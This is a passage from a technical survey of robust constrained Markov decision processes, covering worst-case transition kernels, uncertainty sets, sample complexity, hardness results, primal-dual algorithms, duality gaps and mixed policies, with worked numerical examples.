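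Rectangularity has not been needed so far, but it ensures that the solution is the worst-case cost. No kernel in U gives a higher cost than the solution, since T always uses a next-state distribution at least as bad as that kernel's. The maximising distributions for all states and actions together form a kernel whose cost equals the solution. If U is rectangular, it contains this kernel. Otherwise the kernel may lie outside U, and the solution is then only an upper bound, as with the crate of unknown friction.

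Grand-Clément describes the computation as a decision process in which the adversary is the agent and its actions are next-state distributions. Standard methods therefore apply, including policy iteration, which alternates between computing the cost of the current kernel and replacing its distributions with the worst ones for that cost. The sets U(s,a) don't need to be convex, because a weighted sum is largest at a corner. The valve and pump problem, in which a high-cost kernel lay halfway between two harmless ones, can't arise here because a rectangular set containing both harmless kernels also contains the one in which the valve always sticks and the pump always fails, which has a cost of 98.

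The starting guess matters when the computation stops early. With γ = 0.99 and step costs between 0 and 1, starting at 100 in every state gives tables that fall towards W from above, so each is a safe estimate, while starting at 0 gives estimates that are too low. From either start, 688 rounds bring the error below 0.1. The guarantee is weaker for the kernel found along the way. By Grand-Clément's bound, if the table is correct to within 0.1, the kernel's cost is guaranteed only to be within 19.8 of the worst case.

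### Finding the worst next-state distribution

Each round requires solving the inner maximisation for every state and action. Suppose a machine's next state is normal, worn or failed, with nominal probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the current estimates of future cost from those states are 5, 20 and 60. The expected future cost under the nominal probabilities is 13.5.

For a total-variation ball of radius ρ, the adversary moves probability ρ from the lowest-cost next state to the highest-cost one. If the lowest-cost state has probability less than ρ, the adversary takes the rest from the state with the next lowest cost. With ρ = 0.1, the probabilities become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the expectation rises by 0.1 × (60 − 5) to 19.0. If the current step has zero cost, the updated value is 0.99 × 19.0 = 18.8, compared with 13.4 under the nominal model.

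Contamination has a closed form, because the free part of the distribution goes entirely to the costliest state:

(1−δ) Σ p̂(s′) v(s′) + δ max v.

For a KL ball, the search over distributions reduces to a search over a single number θ:

max Σ p(s′) v(s′) = min_{θ>0} { θ ln Σ p̂(s′) e^{v(s′)/θ} + θρ }.

The worst distribution multiplies each nominal probability by e^{v(s′)/θ} and rescales the results to sum to one, so high-cost states become more likely while impossible states stay impossible. With ρ = 0.05, the expression in braces equals 20.1 at θ = 40, reaches its minimum of 19.3 at θ = 62.6, and rises to 20.0 at θ = 100. Every θ gives a valid upper bound, so an inexact search over θ can overestimate the worst-case cost but not underestimate it. Grand-Clément gives the same identity for rewards, where the worst-case value is called the entropic value at risk.

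| Set | Size | Normal (5) | Worn (20) | Failed (60) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model only | 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 13.5 |
| Total variation | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 19.0 |
| Contamination | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 18.2 |
| 2-norm | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 17.5 |
| Chi-squared | 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 18.7 |
| Wasserstein | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 17.5 |
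| KL divergence | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 19.3 |

The Wasserstein row is based on assumed distances of 1 between worn and each of the other two states, and 2 between normal and failed. Moving probability from worn to failed then adds 40 units of cost per unit of distance, compared with 27.5 for moving it from normal to failed, so the adversary moves probability only from the worn state.

For p-norm balls, the worst case is the nominal expectation plus a correction, which Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes*, write as the radius times a generalised standard deviation:

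Σ p̂(s′) v(s′) + β σ_q(v), where σ_q(v) = min_ω ‖v − ω‖_q and 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Subtracting a constant ω from every value doesn't affect the result because the changes in probability add up to zero. For p = 2, the best ω is the mean of the three values, σ₂ is 40.2, and the correction is 4.0. For p = 1, σ is half the gap between the largest and smallest values. Since the 1-norm is twice the total variation, this gives the same 5.5 as above.

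The formula requires a radius small enough that no probability turns negative. This condition is hard to meet in a large model, where most states can't follow most others and so have a nominal probability of exactly zero. If we add a fourth state with future cost 0 and nominal probability 0, the formula for p = 1 gives 19.5 because it subtracts probability from a state that has none. The true worst case is still 19.0, so the formula overstates the cost, which is safer than understating it.

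The correction also shows what a policy pays for robustness. If each state and action has its own radius β(s,a), solving the Bellman equation gives

worst-case cost = nominal cost + γ σ_q(W) Σ μ(s,a) β(s,a),

where μ is the occupancy measure under the nominal model. A policy that rarely visits badly modelled states therefore needs much less than the uniform margin from the simulation lemma.

### Learning the worst case from nominal samples

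The formulas above need the nominal probabilities. A simulator usually provides only samples, and none at all from the worst-case kernel. Temporal-difference learning handles the ordinary problem by nudging the estimate V(s), after each observed step from s to s′, towards the target c + γV(s′). The robust version changes the target:

- for contamination, c + γ[ (1−δ) V(s′) + δ max V ];
- for a p-norm ball, c + γ[ V(s′) + β σ_q(V) ].

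Each target, averaged over next states drawn from the nominal model, equals the right-hand side of the robust Bellman equation if the p-norm radius is small enough. The correction depends only on the current table V, so the learner does not need to simulate the adversary.

A KL ball is harder to handle this way because its formula contains the logarithm of an average. With one sampled next state, the minimum over θ is V(s′), so the estimate gives no protection against model error. More samples help, but the estimate still tends to understate the worst-case cost. In the machine example, about 35 per cent of batches of ten samples contain no failure. One such batch, with eight normal and two worn states, gives a worst case of 10.0 instead of 19.3.

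Sampling can also miss danger if the nominal simulator never enters the failed state. V(failed) then stays at its initial value, and a correction that relies on max V is wrong however long training lasts. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* assumes that every state has at least some minimum probability of being visited under each policy's worst-case kernel, and suggests using random starting states to ensure this. Starting some simulated runs in the failed state would serve the same purpose here.

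According to Ganguly and colleagues, estimating the worst-case value to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples for KL, total-variation and chi-squared balls. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization* cites the same rate for p-norm balls. Robustness therefore leaves the usual dependence on ε unchanged, although the constants can differ greatly. But an algorithm that improves its policy over 1/ε² rounds, with a fresh evaluation in each, needs about 1/ε⁴ samples in total, so halving ε multiplies the number of samples by 16.

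The contraction argument fails without discounting, because a factor of γ = 1 does not shrink the error. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Policy Evaluation for Robust Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still proves that on the order of 1/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to estimate the worst-case long-run average to within ε. Earlier analyses had shown only that the estimates eventually converge.

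### Approximating the values in large problems

A table with one entry per state is impossible for most robots. The usual substitute is a function with adjustable weights, for example V(s) = ψ(s)·w, where ψ(s) is a list of features of the state. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization* sets out a robust update of this kind, due to Zhou and colleagues. For costs it reads

w ← w + α ψ(s) [ c + γ ψ(s′)·w + γβ‖w₋₁‖ − ψ(s)·w ],

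where α is the step size and w₋₁ is w without its first weight. The first feature is constant, so its weight can't affect how the value changes when the next state does.

The term β‖w₋₁‖ comes from an integral-probability-metric set. Such a set contains every distribution p under which the expectation of each function f in a chosen class is within β of its nominal value. If the class consists of feature combinations with weights of norm at most 1, then V is a constant plus ‖w₋₁‖ times a member of the class, so the expectation of V can rise by at most β‖w₋₁‖. This is convenient, but it ties the uncertainty set to the features. If a failed machine and a normal one have the same features, the approximation gives them the same future cost, and moving probability between them appears to have no effect on the expected future cost.

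Approximation errors also build up. If the fitted values differ from the right-hand side of the Bellman equation by up to e in each state, the contraction property bounds the final error by e/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 can make the computed worst-case cost wrong by 10, which is the entire cost limit in the running example. Convergence proofs often don't show how to control this error. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization*, for instance, assumes that its evaluator is accurate to a fixed tolerance at every state and action.

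Fitting can even destroy the contraction, because the learner collects its data under the nominal kernel but the target uses a different one. A common safeguard is to assume that γp(s′|s,a) ≤ βp̂(s′|s,a) for some β < 1 (a new constant, not the radius) and every kernel in the set. Ganguly and colleagues use this condition in their convergence proof and note that earlier work on robust learning also relied on it. The condition is very strict. At γ = 0.99, no next state can be more than about 1 per cent likelier than in the nominal model, so a set in which the probability of a hazard can double from 0.001 to 0.002 violates it.

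### Sets that link different states

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that evaluating a fixed policy is strongly NP-hard for general convex uncertainty sets. Grand-Clément presents a short proof of NP-hardness that uses only one action, so only one policy exists. In this proof, a process moves along the edges of a directed graph with n vertices. Each step has a cost of 1 at every vertex except the starting one, where the cost is 0. The uncertainty set contains every transition kernel on these edges for which the probabilities entering each vertex add up to 1, as do those leaving it. Because of the condition on entering probabilities, the transition probabilities at different states cannot be chosen independently.

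The adversary raises the cost by keeping the process away from the free vertex. Under the linking condition, the process returns there in at most n steps on average. Given this limit, the discounted cost is highest when every return takes exactly n steps, which is possible only if the graph has a cycle through every vertex (a Hamiltonian cycle). The worst-case cost therefore reaches 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γⁿ) exactly when such a cycle exists, so a polynomial-time algorithm for computing the worst-case cost could also decide whether a graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, which is an NP-complete problem.

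Computing the worst-case cost is hard even for the r-rectangular sets of the previous section if the cost depends on the next state. Suppose one unknown distribution p over the vertices of an undirected graph generates every next state, and a step costs 1 if it moves between adjacent vertices and 0 otherwise. The largest expected cost per step is 1 − 1/ω, where ω is the size of the largest group of mutually adjacent vertices, and finding ω is NP-hard. Grand-Clément credits ChatGPT with finding this proof. Many simulators charge a cost for landing in a bad state. This causes no difficulty with a rectangular set, because the cost can go inside the inner maximisation, next to γW(s′).

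Hardness for general sets leaves room for special ones. Kumar and colleagues study a single p-norm ball around the whole kernel, so that a large error in one state leaves less room for errors elsewhere. They divide the total radius among states and actions in every possible way. Each division gives an sa-rectangular ball, and the worst case over the original set is the worst over all divisions. A binary search then finds the penalty λ that robustness adds to the nominal value. At each step it computes a quantity F(λ) and raises the guess if F(λ) > λ. (Their lemma prints the test the wrong way round, but their algorithm has it right.)

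The search needs few steps, but computing F(λ) means maximising a norm over non-negative vectors, which is NP-hard for general matrices. Kumar and colleagues argue that the known hardness proof doesn't apply to their sets, but they don't prove that the problem is easy. For p = 2 they use an eigenvector method, which found much larger penalties than random search in the same time. A general-purpose optimiser did slightly better on average but sometimes got stuck. This gap in the theory matters for a safety limit because a maximiser that misses the true maximum underestimates the worst-case cost.

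Another model, known as "lightning does not strike twice", lets the kernel depart from the nominal one at most k times in a run. Adding the number of remaining departures to the state makes the problem rectangular again, with k+1 copies of each state. In the two-state hazard example with a nominal hazard of 0.001, an adversary that can raise the hazard to 0.1 at every step produces an expected cost of 90.8. If it can raise the hazard only once, it does so immediately, and the expected cost is 17.9. This model suits rare shocks, such as a gust of wind, much better than permanent modelling errors.

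An adversary may also have one KL budget ρ for an entire run of fixed length, to spend wherever it does most damage. For a deterministic policy, Grand-Clément's identity for entropic value at risk implies a worst-case expected total of

min_{θ>0} { θ ln E[ e^{Z/θ} ] + θρ },

where Z is the total cost of a run under the nominal model. For each θ, one can compute the expectation by working backwards through the steps or estimate it from simulated runs, although a few very expensive runs may dominate the estimate.

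Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, handle long-run averages without dynamic programming. Their adversary chooses one transition kernel and never changes it, so a policy that keeps learning can eventually match the best policy for that kernel. The best achievable worst-case average reward is therefore the lowest optimal average reward among the kernels in the uncertainty set. But a long-run average ignores any finite period of learning, and Wang and Si prove that a policy can be optimal by this criterion yet perform arbitrarily badly at first, which makes the criterion poorly suited to limiting harm.

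Most algorithms for RCMDPs use rectangular uncertainty sets and run robust evaluation as a subroutine. For the common ball-shaped sets, evaluating a policy takes one run for its worst-case reward and one for each worst-case cost. Each run can reach any accuracy, in time that grows moderately with the number of states and actions and with the effective horizon. The runs are independent, and each may end at a different kernel. But a single policy has to do well in all of them at once, and finding the best such policy can be NP-hard even when every evaluation is easy.

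## Lagrangian methods and the duality gap

The earliest algorithms for RCMDPs carried over the method that works for ordinary CMDPs, in which a Lagrange multiplier turns the cost limit into a price. With worst cases in place of expected totals, the Lagrangian becomes

L(π,λ) = min_{P∈U} R(π,P) − λ ( max_{P∈U} C(π,P) − d ).

Training alternates between two steps. One changes the policy so as to raise L. The other changes the multiplier according to the measured cost C,

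λ ← max( 0, λ + β (C − d) ),

where β is a step size. The price of cost goes up while the policy is over its limit and comes down while it is under. Optimisation theory calls the policy the primal variable and the multiplier the dual variable, hence the name "primal-dual methods".

Four such algorithms appeared between 2020 and 2025. They differ in the kernels they use to evaluate reward and cost, in how they find those kernels, and in their theoretical guarantees. All four face the difficulty that the duality gap, which is zero for ordinary CMDPs, can be positive for robust ones.

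### Four primal-dual algorithms

The robust constrained policy gradient of Russel and colleagues uses only the kernel that is worst for the main objective, as noted earlier. After each simulated run it changes the policy's parameters θ by

θ ← θ + α Σₜ (Gₜ − λHₜ) ∇ ln π(aₜ|sₜ),

where Gₜ and Hₜ are the discounted reward and cost from step t onwards and α is a step size. Actions that lead to high reward at low cost become more likely. The multiplier moves on a slower schedule, so that the policy has time to adapt to each price.

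Russel and colleagues assume an sa-rectangular set made of 1-norm balls. They say standard arguments show that their method converges to a local saddle point, but they give neither the proof nor a rate. At such a point (π,λ), no small change in the policy raises L and no small change in the multiplier lowers it. Their printed pseudocode has the wrong signs for a problem stated in costs, since it picks the most favourable kernel in the set and moves the policy towards higher cost. They tested the method on inventory management, where an agent orders stock to meet random demand. They reported the distribution of returns but not the costs, so the test does not show whether the policy stayed within its cost limit.

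Wang and colleagues object that this update is not the gradient of the worst-case value, because the worst-case kernel changes with the policy. The objection is only partly right. By the envelope theorem, if a single kernel attains the worst case, a small change in the policy changes the worst-case value at the same rate as if that kernel stayed fixed. Simulating the kernel that is worst for the reward therefore gives a correct gradient for the reward, but an incorrect one for the cost if the cost has a different worst kernel. Both gradients are wrong if an algorithm combines worst-case values with runs from the nominal simulator.

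The robust primal-dual method of Wang and colleagues keeps the two worst cases apart and follows the gradient of each:

θ ← θ + α ( ∇R_worst − λ ∇C_worst ), λ ← λ + β ( C_worst − d − bλ ).

The extra term bλ damps the multiplier, and b shrinks towards zero during training. After each update, the algorithm projects θ onto its permitted range and λ onto the interval from 0 to a cap. The cap comes from Slater's condition. If some policy has a worst-case cost at least ζ below the limit, the optimal multiplier is at most 2/((1−γ)ζ), which is 40 for γ = 0.99 and ζ = 5.

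Wang and colleagues prove that if the gradients of L change smoothly, on the order of 1/ε⁴ rounds are enough to reach a point where the remaining gradient is at most 2ε. Such a stationary point may be a poor local optimum. The policy at that point exceeds its limit by at most 2ε, provided the next multiplier update would stay below the cap. Their proposition includes this condition, although they describe the algorithm as always returning a feasible policy. A higher cap makes the condition easier to satisfy but increases the number of rounds.

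Their worked case is the contamination set, whose worst case contains the largest future cost over all states. A maximum has kinks, so the smoothness assumption fails. They replace it with a log-sum-exp function, which in terms of cost is

max v ≈ (1/k) ln Σ e^{k v(s)}.

For n states, this smooth version exceeds the true maximum by at most (ln n)/k and never falls below it, so it never understates the worst-case cost. When the values are estimated from samples, the proof requires an evaluation error of order ε² in each round. Sampling error usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so this takes about 1/ε⁴ samples per round, or 1/ε⁸ in total. Halving ε therefore multiplies the data needed by 256.

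Wang and colleagues tested their method on random decision processes, a frozen-lake grid and a taxi grid, with contamination levels of 0.2 and 0.3. Its policies met the worst-case limit, while those of an ordinary primal-dual method did not. They also earned more reward than those of a heuristic that used robust values with the ordinary policy gradient. Most of the constrained quantities were random numbers, so the results are evidence that the algorithm works as an optimiser but provide little evidence about safety in a realistic task.

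In *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Bossens (2023) finds three faults in the method of Russel and colleagues. The method protects either the reward or the cost, but not their combination. It trains the policy against the worst case from the first round onward, which may be too hard to learn from. It also recomputes the worst kernel from a sorted list of estimated values, so one wrong estimate can abruptly change the transitions everywhere.

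For the first fault, Bossens chooses the single kernel that minimises R − λC. For the other two, he trains an adversary, a second network that outputs next-state distributions. The adversary starts at the nominal model and gradually lowers the Lagrangian by gradient steps of the form

∇ = E[ Σₜ V(sₜ₊₁) ∇ ln p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) ],

where V is the penalised value, reward minus λ times cost. A second multiplier penalises the adversary for leaving its 1-norm ball. Bossens computes the gradient of that penalty on randomly drawn states and actions, because an adversary trained on its own trajectories could reduce the penalty by steering towards states where its deviation happens to be small. He proves that both gradient formulas are correct but gives no convergence rate. In inventory and navigation tests with perturbed dynamics, the version with both changes did best overall.

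Sharing one kernel creates a new problem, because the initial multiplier can determine whether the algorithm detects a cost violation. In the earlier communication network, reward and cost both equal 99h, where h lies between 0.05 and 0.10. Suppose the cost limit is 7 and the agent may refuse traffic. If the multiplier λ starts below 1, accepting all traffic is best, and the adversary does the most damage at h = 0.05, where the cost is only 4.95. λ then falls to zero, and training settles on a policy whose cost reaches 9.9 at h = 0.10. If λ starts above 1, the adversary picks h = 0.10 instead, and λ rises while the cost exceeds 7.

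Bossens and Nitanda (2025), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, also train the policy and a shared adversarial kernel together. Mirror descent is a form of gradient descent suited to probabilities. With KL divergence as the measure of how far each step moves, the policy update takes the form

π_new(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s) exp( η Q(s,a) ),

where η is a step size and Q(s,a) is the expected penalised return after action a in state s. The kernel takes similar steps in the opposite direction and stays within the uncertainty set. The price also reacts faster than in the other methods. With v = C − d for the current excess, the policy step uses λ + βv as the price, and the multiplier update is

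λ ← max( λ + βv, −βv ).

The second entry prevents the price λ + βv from becoming negative when the policy is under its limit.

Bossens and Nitanda assume bounded costs, a convex rectangular set, an initial distribution that covers every state, and a form of Slater's condition. With exact values and gradients, they derive an error that shrinks like 1/T over T rounds when squared distance measures the step size, and like e^(−T) when the objective includes an entropy term that favours random policies. With values estimated from T samples, the rate is 1/T^(1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as much data. These rates describe convergence on the robust Lagrangian, and they apply to finding the best robustly feasible policy only if solving the Lagrangian problem also solves the constrained one. Bossens and Nitanda state that Slater's condition ensures this by making the duality gap zero.

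### Why the proof of strong duality fails

In an ordinary CMDP, blending two policies' occupancy measures gives the occupancy measure of a third stationary policy. This makes the best reward a concave function of the cost limit, and strong duality relies on that concavity. In an RCMDP, the reward is evaluated under one kernel and the cost under another, so each policy corresponds to a pair of occupancy measures. Both must imply the same action probabilities in every state, but blending two such pairs usually breaks this condition. For example, the blended reward measure may imply a probability of 0.37 for an action in some state, while the blended cost measure implies 0.42 for the same action. No stationary policy can match both, so the best reward need not be concave in the cost limit.

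The usual proof of strong duality can fail even with a single worst case. Wang and colleagues had expected a zero gap, but they found a robust decision process in which the occupancy measures of all policies, each taken under that policy's own worst kernel, do not form a convex set. Two policies may have different worst kernels, and therefore different flow equations. The lack of convexity does not show that a gap exists, since strong duality can hold for other reasons. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* showed in 2025, with a two-state example, that a gap can exist.

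### A gap in two states

One can picture the example as a machine that is either running or in service. It earns 1 for each running step and nothing during service, which lasts one step. While running, the machine can request service or carry on. A request fails with probability p, in which case the machine keeps running. Only p is uncertain, and it may lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. The expected discounted time in service must be at least ρ for every such p.

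Take γ = 0.5 and start with the machine running. The discounted times in the two states add up to 2, so the requirement is also a cost limit of the usual kind, with a cost of 1 per running step and d = 2 − ρ. Reward and cost are then the same quantity, the time spent running. If the policy requests service with probability x, that time is

4 / (2 + x(1−p)).

The reward is lowest when requests succeed most often, at p = 0.25. The cost is highest when they succeed least often, at p = 0.75. Hence

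worst-case reward = 16/(8+3x) and worst-case service time = 2x/(8+x).

Even a machine that always requests service gets a worst-case service time of only 2/9, or 0.222, so no larger ρ is feasible. For smaller ρ, the policy should request service just often enough, with x = 8ρ/(2−ρ). The best worst-case reward of a stationary policy is therefore

(2−ρ)/(1+ρ).

For the dual value, consider the Lagrangian at a fixed multiplier:

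16/(8+3x) + λ ( 2x/(8+x) − ρ ).

As a function of x, it is largest at one of the two ends, x = 0 or x = 1. Never requesting service gives 2 − λρ, and always requesting it gives 16/11 + λ(2/9 − ρ). The larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at λ = 27/11, so the dual value is

2 − 27ρ/11.

| Required service ρ | Chance of requesting service | Best stationary reward | Dual value | Gap |
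|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.205 | 1.857 | 1.877 | 0.020 |
| 0.10 | 0.421 | 1.727 | 1.755 | 0.027 |
| 0.15 | 0.649 | 1.609 | 1.632 | 0.023 |
| 0.20 | 0.889 | 1.500 | 1.509 | 0.009 |
| 0.222 | 1 | 1.455 | 1.455 | 0 |

The best stationary reward is a convex function of ρ, but the duality proof needs a concave one. The dual value lies on the straight line joining the two ends of this curve, and the duality gap is the vertical distance between the curve and the line.

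If p is known, the gap disappears. Reward and service time then refer to the same kernel and add up to 2, so the best policy spends exactly ρ in service and earns 2 − ρ. With λ = 1, the Lagrangian also equals 2 − ρ for every policy. At ρ = 0.10, both values are 1.9.

The printed version of the example uses ρ = 1 and reports a gap of 21/22. That number is wrong because worst-case service time cannot exceed 2/9, so no policy is feasible at ρ = 1. The formulas above still give values there, 1/2 for the constrained problem and −5/11 for the dual, which differ by 21/22. These values cannot both be correct, because a dual value can never lie below the value of the constrained problem. The theorem still holds, since there is a duality gap for every ρ strictly between 0 and 2/9.

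A gap of 0.027 is less than 2 per cent of the reward, but the gap can be larger with a longer horizon. At γ = 0.99, with the same range for p and a requirement halfway to the feasible maximum, the best stationary reward is 75.2 and the dual value is 78.7, a gap of nearly 5 per cent. The size of the gap in realistic problems is unknown, and the example gives no reason to assume it is always small.

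The example also contradicts Bossens and Nitanda's statement that Slater's condition implies a zero duality gap. Their condition requires that, for each kernel, some policy keeps the cost strictly below the limit. At ρ = 0.10, always requesting service does this for every p. However, their Lagrangian evaluates reward and cost under the same kernel. Since reward and cost are the same quantity in this example, the Lagrangian at λ = 1 equals 1.9 for every policy and every p. No other multiplier gives a lower dual value, so the gap to the best stationary policy is 0.173, more than six times the gap with separate kernels.

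An agent that knew p could earn 1.9 by adjusting its policy to p. Slater's condition rules out a gap for each kernel taken alone, but an RCMDP needs one policy for all kernels. The fast rates of Bossens and Nitanda therefore do not show how quickly their algorithm approaches the best robustly feasible policy.

With separate kernels, the best stationary policy at ρ = 0.10 requests service with probability 0.421. At λ = 2.48 the gradient of the Lagrangian is zero there, but the point is a minimum in x rather than a maximum. After a small disturbance, gradient ascent moves away from it, towards never or always requesting service, so plain primal-dual steps cannot settle on the best policy however small they are. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization* notes that a positive gap does not by itself rule out convergence of every primal-dual algorithm, and damping or other changes may help. The paper's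 own method drops multipliers and switches between improving the reward and reducing the violation, as a later section describes.

### Mixed policies close the gap

Zhang and colleagues had proposed a different remedy in 2024, before the counterexample appeared. They keep the multiplier but enlarge the set of policies to include mixed policies. A mixed policy draws one policy at random from a list at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. They define its worst-case reward as the average of the listed policies' worst-case rewards, weighted by the probability of drawing each policy, and define its worst-case cost the same way.

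Both quantities are then linear in the weights, so choosing the best weights is a linear program. Strong duality follows if Slater's condition holds. With one limit, a mixture of two deterministic policies is enough, because the linear program has an optimal solution with at most two positive weights.

In the machine example at ρ = 0.10, the best mixture draws "always request service" with probability 0.45 and "never request service" with probability 0.55. Its worst-case service time is 0.45 × 2/9 = 0.10, which is exactly the limit. Its worst-case reward is 0.45 × 16/11 + 0.55 × 2 = 1.755, which equals the dual value. The mixture closes the gap by giving the constrained problem a better solution.

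In an ordinary CMDP, mixing brings no such gain, because some stationary policy has the same occupancy measure as the mixture. A stationary policy can also match the mixture in the machine example, but only for one value of p at a time. It would have to request service with probability 0.373 at p = 0.25 and 0.421 at p = 0.75. To satisfy the limit at p = 0.75, a stationary policy must use 0.421 for every value of p, which gives up some reward at p = 0.25.

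Mixing gives a weaker guarantee, because the limit holds on average over the draws and not for each policy drawn. In 55 per cent of episodes the machine receives no service. An operator who redraws every day for a large fleet may accept this, since the fleet as a whole gets its required service. But if the operator draws a policy once for a single machine and keeps it, there is a 55 per cent chance that the machine is never serviced. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization* objects that mixing redefines the constrained problem instead of solving it, and the objection is persuasive for safety limits.

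The definition is conservative in one respect, because it averages each policy's separate worst-case cost, as if the adversary saw which policy was drawn before choosing a kernel. If the real kernel doesn't depend on the draw, the same kernel applies to every policy on the list, and the true worst-case average cost may be lower.

Zhang and colleagues find the mixture by treating the problem as a repeated game between a policy player and a multiplier player. In each round:

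1. The policy player finds the best policy for the current multiplier.
2. The algorithm averages all policies so far into a mixture with equal weights, and averages the multipliers too.
3. It stops if the best Lagrangian value against the average multiplier is within a tolerance ω of the lowest value that any multiplier gives for the mixture.
4. Otherwise the multiplier player updates λ with a no-regret method, one whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed multiplier in hindsight.

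With standard no-regret methods, the number of rounds grows like 1/ω². In the machine example, the multiplier fluctuates around 27/11, and the best response switches between never and always requesting service. This switching stops plain gradient steps from settling, but it does no harm here because the algorithm returns the average over rounds, and "always" is the best response in about 45 per cent of them.

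### Greedy improvement and its limits

Solving the game requires finding the best policy for each multiplier, which is now the hard step. Checking every deterministic policy is infeasible in all but tiny problems, since even 10 states with 4 actions each give more than a million policies. In ordinary decision processes, greedy improvement avoids this search by picking the action in each state with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. Greedy improvement also works for robust processes without constraints and for constrained processes with a known kernel.

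Zhang and colleagues prove that the shortcut fails in general when a problem has both robustness and constraints. No Bellman-type update can simultaneously be linear in the policy's action probabilities, shrink errors by the factor γ, and have the penalised worst-case value as its fixed point for every policy and multiplier. Linearity is the property that makes greedy choices optimal.

A small example shows what goes wrong. From state A, the process moves to state B with probability between 0.4 and 0.6 and otherwise ends. In B, the agent either works, for a reward of 11 and a cost of 10, or rests, for neither, and the process then ends. Let λ = 1 and γ = 0.99. Seen from B, working is worth 11 − 10 = 1, so a greedy agent works. Seen from A, the worst-case reward of working uses the probability 0.4 and the worst-case cost uses 0.6, so working is worth

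0.99 × (0.4 × 11 − 0.6 × 10) = −1.58,

and resting is better. The best action in B therefore depends on where the process started. The penalised value in B leaves out how the number 1 splits into reward and cost, and the adversary exploits exactly that split.

Zhang and colleagues prove their theorem with a different example, which has a sign error in the printed version. They require the constrained quantity to stay above its threshold, but their Lagrangian subtracts it, which penalises higher values. With the sign corrected, their example no longer produces the contradiction they need. The impossibility result still holds, because the example with states A and B produces that contradiction when the reward for working is lowered to 10. A policy that works in B and one that rests there then have the same penalised value in B, zero, but different values in A, where they behave identically.

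Greedy improvement does work for R-contamination sets if the model contains a suitable failed state. Zhang and colleagues assume that this state has no exit, no reward and none of the utility that the constraint requires. If the constraint is instead written as a limit on cost, the state incurs the highest possible cost for ever, like the failed state in the earlier hazard example. The adversary then does the most damage to both reward and constraint by sending its share δ of the probability to the failed state at every step. Because reward and utility are both zero after failure, each evaluation reduces to an ordinary one under the nominal model with discount factor γ(1−δ).

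In this special case, a single kernel is the worst for both the reward and the cost of every policy, so the two worst cases don't conflict. The RCMDP reduces to an ordinary CMDP under that kernel, which has no duality gap even among stationary policies, so mixing is unnecessary.

Many cost limits don't fit the assumption. For example, a crashed drone earns nothing, but it also stops using energy. If the limit is on energy, the worst kernel for the reward makes the drone crash, while the worst kernel for the cost keeps it flying, so the problem again requires two kernels.

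Where the assumption holds, robust training amounts to training with a shorter horizon. The threshold and all tests of the finished policy must still use the original discount factor, because the cost limit is defined over the original horizon.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car-racing task. The car earns reward for each piece of track it covers. One constraint limits slow driving, another limits driving near the edge, and going too far off the track counts as failure. The non-robust baseline used a discount factor of 0.95, which gives an effective horizon of 20 steps. The two robust versions used 0.925 and 0.90, which correspond to contamination levels of about 0.026 and 0.053 and to horizons of 13.3 and 10 steps. Each version trained for 25 rounds and returned an equal mixture of 25 policies.

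The researchers then changed the car's engine power, inertia, braking strength or steering angle and tested the mixtures with the original discount factor. Mixtures trained with shorter horizons satisfied the constraints better, and for some steering changes they also earned more reward than the baseline.

The result is encouraging, but it comes from one task and three random seeds, with no other robust method for comparison. The theory does not predict how much protection to expect, because the shifts altered the car's physics at every step, whereas the contamination set models a small chance of sudden failure. The tests also evaluated each mixture by its average over 25 policies, which can be within the limits even when individual policies break them.

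## Local minima and the computational hardness of finding a safe policy

Mixed policies close the duality gap, but an algorithm still has to find the best policy for each multiplier, and greedy improvement usually fails at that. The main remaining tool is gradient descent on the policy's action probabilities. It works well in an ordinary decision process, even though the expected cost is not convex in those probabilities. If every state has some chance of being the starting state, a policy that no small change can improve is optimal. This property, called gradient dominance, prevents descent from getting stuck at a suboptimal local minimum.

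With a single transition kernel, the Lagrangian for a fixed multiplier is the cost of an ordinary Markov decision process, so every local minimum is global. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues proved in 2024 that the robust Lagrangian can have local minima that are not global, even with only two kernels. This can happen at a fixed multiplier, so it is a separate obstacle from the duality gap.

### Gradients that cancel

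Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues treat the objective as a cost to minimise. If F(π) is its worst-case value and C(π) is the worst-case constraint cost, the Lagrangian is F(π) + λ(C(π) − d), which the policy should make small.

Their example has two states that matter, A and B, and two actions. Under kernel P₂, every action leads to B. Kernel P₁ is the same except that action 1 in B leads back to A. The objective cost is 1 per step, but action 1 in A is free. The constraint cost is also 1 per step, but there action 2 in A is free. Two further states, in which actions have no effect, ensure that P₁ is always the worst kernel for the objective and P₂ the worst for the constraint. The process starts in each of the four states with equal probability. At γ = 0.9 the four deterministic policies have these costs:

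| Action in A | Action in B | Objective F | Constraint C | F + C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 9.75 | 9.50 | 19.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 9.50 | 9.75 | 19.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 9.75 | 9.50 | 19.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 7.25 | 9.75 | 17.00 |

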